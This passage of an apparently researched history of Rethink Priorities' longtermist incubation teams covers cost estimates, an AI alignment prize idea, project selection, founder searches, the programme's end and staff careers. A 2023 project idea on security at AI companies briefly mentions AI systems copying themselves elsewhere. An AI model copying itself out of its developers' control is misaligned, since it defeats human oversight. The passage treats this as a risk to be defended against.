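Vasco Grilo, one of three people at ALLFED who had helped Buhl with the study, disagreed in the comments with her view that the project had limited downsides. Grilo had estimated that for 59 of 145 countries, preventing food shortages in that country alone would do more harm than good in expectation. Grilo argued that a country that avoids famine keeps more of its economy and therefore more influence over the world's future, and assumed that this greater influence would be bad if the country scores poorly on social and economic measures.

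Grilo acknowledged significant uncertainty about that assumption, and the objection is weak without it. Grilo's background analysis, *Increase in future potential due to mitigating food shocks*, was not an ALLFED project. Grilo estimated that preventing shortages everywhere would increase the future's potential by 37.8 basis points, about twice the risk in Buhl's model. But the estimate ranged from a loss of 73.7 basis points to a gain of 201, so it is unclear whether the work would help.

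The later *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* also examines a pilot. It focuses on testing one resilient food because no pilot had yet shown what would delay rapid production. It estimates a 20% chance of nuclear winter after a large nuclear war, compared with Buhl's 11%.

### A billion-dollar prize

For Rethink Priorities, Joe O'Brien spent about 16 hours on the idea of a large, heavily advertised prize for solving problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had raised the possibility of spending around $1 billion.

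O'Brien estimated how much research time a prize would attract, using the Millennium Prizes for seven famous mathematical problems as a guide. O'Brien took someone else's estimate that people had spent a million hours on one of the problems and multiplied it by seven, which gave 7 million hours over about 20 years. By O'Brien's rough count, people had spent 3.1 million hours on AI safety in total.

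In O'Brien's middle case, an alignment prize would attract 175,000 hours of work, a fortieth as much as the Millennium Prizes. A $1 billion prize would then cost about $5,700 per hour, and a $100 million prize that attracted as much work would cost about $570 per hour. O'Brien gave a 5% chance to a very successful case, in which the prize would attract 1.75 million hours. Each hour would then cost about $570 with the larger prize or $57 with the smaller.

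These figures estimate the cost of research time, while Buhl's estimates the cost of reducing risk, so they are hard to compare. The Millennium Prizes are also a doubtful baseline. They pay $1 million each, so prestige probably explains much more of the effort than money does. O'Brien came to doubt the comparison after Oliver Zhang, who had experience with AI safety contests, pointed out how much the prizes benefit from their standing among mathematicians.

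The bigger obstacle was finding a question worth the prize money. Researchers disagreed about which problems mattered most, and many had no clear test for a correct answer. A badly chosen question could waste people's time, embarrass the field or encourage work that made AI more powerful without making it safer. O'Brien was "mildly excited" about the prize, but only if the organisers ran it especially well.

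### The 2023 round

The team started again the following spring. Buhl (2023) asked the public for ideas in *What longtermist projects would you like to see implemented?* and said the team hoped to incubate two or three projects that year. The new list had around 300 ideas, about 80% from outside and 20% from the team's own brainstorming. Three researchers spent about 100 hours narrowing them down.

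The team first scored the ideas on a weighted factor model, spending about two minutes on each. The impact score was essentially a guess at what a project would achieve if its founders did unusually well. One or two trusted specialists in each field then reviewed the leading ideas. Next, one researcher spent about half an hour on each of the top 30, and another checked the reasoning. The team also consulted specialists again about some of these ideas.

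In June the renamed Existential Security team published 20 of the projects through Rethink Priorities. It tentatively picked out five:

- **Security at leading AI companies.** The project would steer skilled security staff to these companies, to make it harder for outsiders to steal powerful models and for AI systems to copy themselves elsewhere.
- **Coordination between AI companies.** Someone would bring the companies together to agree on safety standards, so that competition put less pressure on them to rush. Research groups were already drafting standards, so the likely gap was in getting companies to adopt them.
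- **Bringing people into AI policy.** The team was interested in programmes for undergraduates and for US conservatives, and in ones separate from effective altruism.
- **Helping AI researchers move into safety.** The team thought that as many as 300 people might be making AI more capable for each person working on safety. It knew of no programme designed for experienced researchers who wanted to switch.
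- **Finding customers for biodefence technology.** Steady sales of germ-killing lights or protective equipment could lower prices and keep manufacturers in business until a pandemic.

Two of the 2022 speedrun subjects, support for independent researchers and alignment prizes, were among the other 15. The prize had shrunk to hundreds of thousands of dollars, or perhaps millions. Resilient food was not on the list. Eleven of the 20 projects dealt mainly with AI, which most of the researchers considered by far the largest existential risk. The team planned to pursue only AI projects that year, so it offered the biodefence idea and several others to anyone else who wanted them. It also left some of its favourites off the list because they were confidential or risky.

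The team estimated a 40% chance that it would drop any given idea after another five to ten hours of work, about the same rate as in late 2022. At that rate, it could expect to drop about eight of the 20. It also thought that some ideas it had left out were probably much better than it realised.

### Snodin's doubts about scoring

By the end of 2023, Snodin thought the weighted factor model had not been the best way to choose projects. When a reader asked why, he replied that, as far as he remembered, the model's results had not differed much from the team's first intuitions. The researchers had also scored projects they barely understood, so he saw little reason to expect the scores to be very informative.

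He would have put more effort into learning what the people at the centre of work on AI risk believed, and why. They knew much more about the field, and he thought this outweighed the danger of bias and groupthink. Another option was to study one area closely, such as US AI policy, and build contacts there before considering specific projects. That knowledge would help the team decide whether a project was needed and what kind of founder could run it.

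Snodin called these views intuitive and held them with low confidence. The 2023 process included specialists, but mostly to comment on ideas that had already scored well. The whole selection exercise also took only about 100 hours, compared with the roughly 5,000 hours (about two and a half full-time years) that Rethink Priorities put into incubation between April and December 2023. The team spent much more time investigating ideas it eventually decided not to pursue. At least once, it seemed to find a clear gap after what it considered a fairly thorough search, then learned that other groups were already working there.

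## Finding founders, launching projects and ending the programme

In 2022 the team usually planned to pick an idea that looked good with an ideal founder in charge, check that it was feasible, and then recruit a founder. It could also find someone unusually able first and then choose a project to suit them, even if another idea looked better before considering who would run it. In the 2023 strategy for Rethink Priorities, Snodin wrote that the match between founder and project might matter as much as the choice of project, because a badly run project may achieve nothing or do harm.

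Another option was to hire a founder in residence, who would be paid to study a field for 3 to 12 months before choosing a project. This would make the career change less risky for the founder. But Rethink Priorities would have to pay the salary, trust the founder with its reputation, and accept that the job might attract people who were better at research than at starting organisations.

Finally, Rethink Priorities' own staff could run the project. Both of the projects that the team got going in 2022 began that way.

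### The projects of 2022

Araujo's main work that year was Condor Camp, which looks for talented Brazilian students and introduces them to longtermist causes. Its pilot was a workshop for 13 university students in Cusco, Peru. In Rethink Priorities' review of the year, Zhang described it as a 10-day workshop but gave its dates as 29 July to 3 August, which is six days. Participants later founded Brazil's first effective altruism university group, at the University of São Paulo, and the country's first university group for AI safety. Zhang credited the camp with this, but had no comparison group of similar students who had not attended.

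Carmen Medina later replaced Araujo as director, and the camp continued after the team that started it had ended. Good Ventures lists a grant of $652,465 that Open Philanthropy recommended for the camp, after earlier support in June 2023. The camp also moved towards AI, and the Brazilian university FGV described a later edition devoted to AI safety. In November 2024 the organisers held a camp for 24 people in South Africa. Medina reported on Manifund, a website where projects publicly apply for grants, that a third of the participants had applied for entry-level positions.

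Snodin spent most of April to September 2022 on EA Pathfinder, which he founded with Claire Boine. It helped people with at least five years of work experience find jobs where they could do more good. By the end of the year it had worked with 110 people, offering career advice, coaching, mentoring and introductions to employers. Snodin stepped back for personal reasons, and the organisation continued under a new name, Successif.

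Neither project came from the team's scoring of ideas. Both were under way before Buhl joined in August and helped finish the scoring model.

Zhang's searches for outside founders produced less. For the shelters project, Zhang wrote private planning documents and recommended two grants. One went to an architect in training, who helped organise a weekend meeting on shelters, and the other to an engineer considering work on them. Zhang found no team well suited to leading the whole project, possibly because the movement lacked people with the right experience, because Zhang didn't spend enough time looking, or because the job was easier than Zhang assumed. Zhang also admitted to doing a "mediocre-to-poor job" of getting cheaper projects of this kind started.

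The search for someone to run an early warning forecasting centre looked more promising. Alex D, who had experience in forecasting and in tracking epidemics and cyber threats, responded enthusiastically to Zhang's March 2022 article. The two met weekly for months to plan an organisation, tentatively called Farpoint, which was still looking for money at the end of the year.

There is no public sign that Farpoint launched under that name. Buhl's December 2023 list of similar projects includes Dendritic, which planned to give early warning of biological catastrophes, but does not connect it with Farpoint. The list also includes ALERT, a proposed team of reservists for major emergencies. A 2022 search for a founder failed, and ALERT's money went to Dendritic.

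The Special Projects team had a wider reach than any of these. Zhang described the main contribution as "just saying that such a team should be created", and others designed and staffed it. Its main service is fiscal sponsorship, which lets a project operate under Rethink Priorities' legal status. When Rethink Priorities announced the programme, its projects included Condor Camp, EA Pathfinder and Epoch, which studies trends in AI. In 2023 it supported 11 outside organisations and initiatives, which together spent $5.1 million, according to kierangreig's review of that year.

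Rethink Priorities' later pitch to new founders, *Existential Security Incubation*, included some of this work in a claimed record of "launching and/or supporting" four projects: Condor Camp, Successif, Epoch and ERA. Team members had co-founded Condor Camp and Successif. Epoch and ERA were clients of the Special Projects team, so they are weak evidence that the researchers could pick an idea and find a founder for it.

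### The goals for 2023

In spring 2023 the team planned to spend 65% of its time on incubation, 10% on urgent opportunities and 25% on broad strategic questions, such as what kind of effective altruism movement people should want. Mike McCormick had gathered a group of entrepreneurs and executives interested in longtermist projects and was tentatively planning a meeting for that summer. The team wanted to bring five detailed proposals to it.

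| Goal | Result by December 2023 |
|---|---|
| Five detailed project proposals by the end of June | Snodin gives no count |
| One new project launched by the end of October | Launch expected in early January |
| One piece of strategic research by the end of October | Dropped in June |
| 11 public research or project outputs by the end of the year | Snodin mentions a list of ideas and one proposal, with another to come |
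| One or two founders in residence within six months | None |

The team changed this plan at a retreat in June, after working to it for only two or three months. Snodin, Buhl, Kraprayoon and Araujo would work only on incubation, and only on projects about AI. Most of the ideas they liked best were already about AI, and a narrower field would let them build up knowledge and contacts. Public concern about AI had also grown, which made some projects look easier to carry out.

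Despite the narrowing, the target launch date had moved from the end of October to the end of November by the time the team applied for money on Manifund that year. Snodin later described the original goals as quite ambitious, and the slow progress made him only slightly or moderately less confident that the team could do this kind of work.

### From 300 ideas to one pair of founders

The team seriously considered 19 of the roughly 300 ideas on the 2023 list and looked for founders for four of those. Only one of these searches was full and formal, and it was the only one that produced a founding team. The other three searches are therefore poor evidence about how many founders were available.

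The successful idea was to prepare university students for careers in US AI policy. People who wanted to research AI safety or AI governance already had programmes to guide them, but there was less for those who might work for Congress, a federal agency or a Washington think tank. Rethink Priorities advertised for one or two founders, with a deadline of 25 September 2023. It offered $4,500–6,500 a month for full-time work during a pilot, plus research help and support from Special Projects. The pilot might be a campus policy competition, held within the first three months.

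Rethink Priorities chose Coby Joseph and Aishwarya Saxena. Joseph had started a university nonprofit that raised $300,000 for charity over three years. Saxena, a lawyer with a background in climate and nuclear law, had worked at a legal software start-up. They had never worked together. According to Manifund's *Field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US*, they would spend four to six months from January 2024 designing and running the pilot.

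Araujo gave the project $25,000 through Manifund to pay for venues, logistics and contractors. Other funders could not decide before January, so Rethink Priorities guaranteed up to $50,000 to cover the founders' pay and support for up to four months, and hoped other donors would later reimburse it. Araujo disclosed a conflict of interest: the idea came from Araujo's former team, Rethink Priorities was sponsoring the project, and Araujo would help oversee it.

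The grant was fully funded, and Snodin wrote in December that the founders would start work in early January. Nobody seems to have published any pilot results, so it is unclear whether the pilot took place or whether an independent organisation followed.

The team had been running another project itself since June. Snodin described it only as work on AI advocacy and said it had helped other advocacy efforts. He didn't name it or say how it had helped, so the claim can't be checked. Neither project seems to have had a public name.

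Buhl also wrote up a proposal for a group that would prepare organisations working on AI risk for sudden changes. For example, the group might imagine strong new evidence that human-level AI was a year away. It would work out the best response, find out what the organisations would actually do, and recommend ways to close the gap. It could also run simulation exercises for their leaders. Buhl suggested a pilot in which two people spent a month on one scenario, costing about $16,000 in salaries.

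She was moderately excited about the proposal but would not strongly recommend it. The people best suited to run it could probably do more good working directly in AI governance, and she wasn't sure the group would find much that others had missed. She had spent only about 20 hours on the research and had no background in AI strategy. She also considered a version that would watch for signs of a crisis, but, as with Zhang's forecasting centre, nobody could say clearly enough what the signs would be.

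### The cost of one launch

Incubation took 2.5 full-time years of work in 2023, most of it by the team itself. Three researchers worked on it for eight months and Araujo for about seven. From August, Special Projects added roughly one full-time person for four months. The total was 35 months, or 2.9 years, before subtracting the 0.4 years spent on the advocacy project.

At the 2022 rate of about $159,000 per full-time year, this work cost nearly $400,000. Adding about $65,000 in starting money for the policy careers project brings the total to roughly $460,000 for one outside project. This total is an estimate because Snodin didn't publish one, and pay or overheads may have changed in 2023. The advocacy work would have cost about $64,000 more.

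Around 86% of the $460,000 is staff time, most of which went on choosing ideas and looking for founders. Snodin thought five full-time staff with the same mix of skills would launch about two projects a year, which is again 2.5 years of work for each. But with only one launch, it is hard to tell whether the next would have been quicker.

Nobody published an estimate of how much the project might reduce existential risk, but its low launch cost means the reduction would not have to be large. A $460,000 project would meet the team's 2022 median bar of $500 million per basis point if it cut existential risk by about one in 11 million. If the bar had fallen to $125 million after FTX, the cut would have to be about one in 2.7 million. The cost of running the organisation after launch would raise both requirements.

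### Why the team stopped

Snodin announced in December 2023 that the team would no longer look for outside founders by default. While it decided what to do next, it would consider other ways to support important projects, such as running them itself. Snodin was also stepping back from his role, but said this was not the reason for the change.

The first reason he gave was funding, which was even tighter after FTX than he had expected. Large funders also took longer to decide. New organisations are less useful when existing ones are short of money, and slow decisions are especially hard on new projects. The team also struggled to raise money for itself.

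Funders were more sceptical of incubation than he had realised. Some wondered whether the field needed more projects or better versions of existing ones. Others thought founders might do better with their own ideas than with ideas they were given. If the hard part was finding excellent founders, it wasn't clear that this team would be good at it. Its members had worked on existential risk for one to five years, and although some had started projects before, funders did not find their background especially convincing.

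His second reason was that AI projects were harder for generalists to incubate. Few of them involved a product or gave quick feedback, so ordinary business experience was less useful. Founders needed to know the field and the people in it, and to care about extreme risks, because a badly run project could easily do harm. This ruled out many of the experienced entrepreneurs the team had hoped to recruit from outside effective altruism.

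Many of the ideas didn't need a new organisation. For example, someone could persuade an existing group to take on a new research agenda. A reader agreed, and argued that larger think tanks could start AI projects more easily because they already had staff, money and a reputation.

Finally, Snodin thought there were fewer strong founders than he had expected. Few candidates for the policy careers project knew much about US policy careers, and 80,000 Hours had fewer good leads than he had hoped. But he was particularly unsure about this, because the team had run only one full search and couldn't offer much financial security, which may have kept the best candidates away.

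Rethink Priorities had applied on Manifund for funding for the team to employ a founder in residence for 12 months. Austin Chen, who approved grants for the site, doubted that the method worked, since he knew of no highly successful technology company that had begun that way. He asked for the names of people the team would like to hire. Snodin replied that nonprofit work on existential risk might be different and that a trial was the way to find out, but he had no names he felt free to share.

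Rethink Priorities applied separately for funding to hire a junior research fellow. When a reader asked about the $61,000 budget, Snodin explained that five months' salary came to $28,750. The rest would cover taxes, travel, equipment, management and operations, with some left over to keep a good fellow on. There is no sign that either application succeeded, and by December Snodin had listed the founder-in-residence programme among the things the team had never tried.

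He also listed other untested approaches. The team could have courted business entrepreneurs, spent much more effort on persuading a few promising people, or built projects around particular founders. It could have copied Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator that trains a group of people together and lets them try working with possible co-founders. Several promising founders already in the movement had asked for help unprompted, but the team had been able to offer them little.

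In 2023 the team mostly tested one method, starting with a project, and tested it fully once. Snodin still thought incubation could work for a team with more experience of founding organisations, better contacts and committed funders. He expected money for new AI projects to become much easier to find within one or two years. He often advised people who wanted to start an incubator to found something themselves first.

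### The end of the team

Rethink Priorities does not seem to have announced when the Existential Security team closed. In mid-November 2023 it still planned to help launch AI projects the following year. Before the policy careers project started in January, Araujo had already described Existential Security as a "previous team" in the project's Manifund application and listed IAPS as the current employer of both Araujo and Kraprayoon. Open Philanthropy still listed Existential Security among the programmes that its January 2024 grant would fund.

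On 12 March 2024 a reader pointed out that Rethink Priorities no longer listed any staff under existential security or AI governance. The Existential Security team therefore ended between December 2023 and March 2024. Wildeford replied to the reader on 3 May with the remark about a "new banner", which covered both teams. That account fits Araujo and Kraprayoon, who moved to IAPS, better than it fits Snodin and Buhl, who went to work elsewhere. Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations team, which compares causes and the assumptions behind them, now did the organisation's research on AI and existential risk.

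### What the staff did next

Araujo became a research manager at IAPS and continued to advise Condor Camp, according to Araujo's website. A later IAPS job advertisement, *(Senior) Programs Associate*, lists Araujo as the organisation's programmes lead. Kraprayoon worked at IAPS as a researcher. O'Brien first moved from General Longtermism to the AI Governance and Strategy team, in 2023. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists O'Brien as an IAPS researcher who studies how to evaluate and report new AI capabilities, and as a former AI Safety Entrepreneurship Fellow.

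Buhl moved into research on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already use them in aviation and nuclear power. At the Centre for the Governance of AI, Buhl co-wrote *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which explains how companies and governments could apply the method to the most capable AI systems. A more practical paper, written with the UK's AI Safety Institute, followed a month later. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks the ability to carry out dangerous cyberattacks.

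The institute later changed its name to the AI Security Institute. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, an article on its website by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, recommends safety cases as a way for developers to put their published safety plans into practice.

Snodin, who now uses the name Benedict Bruckamp, also went to the UK institute, as a project manager. He then worked as a contractor for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on its measure of the length of task a model can complete. According to his online profile, he now leads model evaluations at SaferAI.

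Zhang became a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. Forethought's *Linch Zhang* also lists a newsletter, The Linchpin, and work as a fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund. Zhang had been a guest manager there while leading General Longtermism. After the survey of AI governance experts, Räuker was working by 2023 on better ways for researchers in that field to share their findings.
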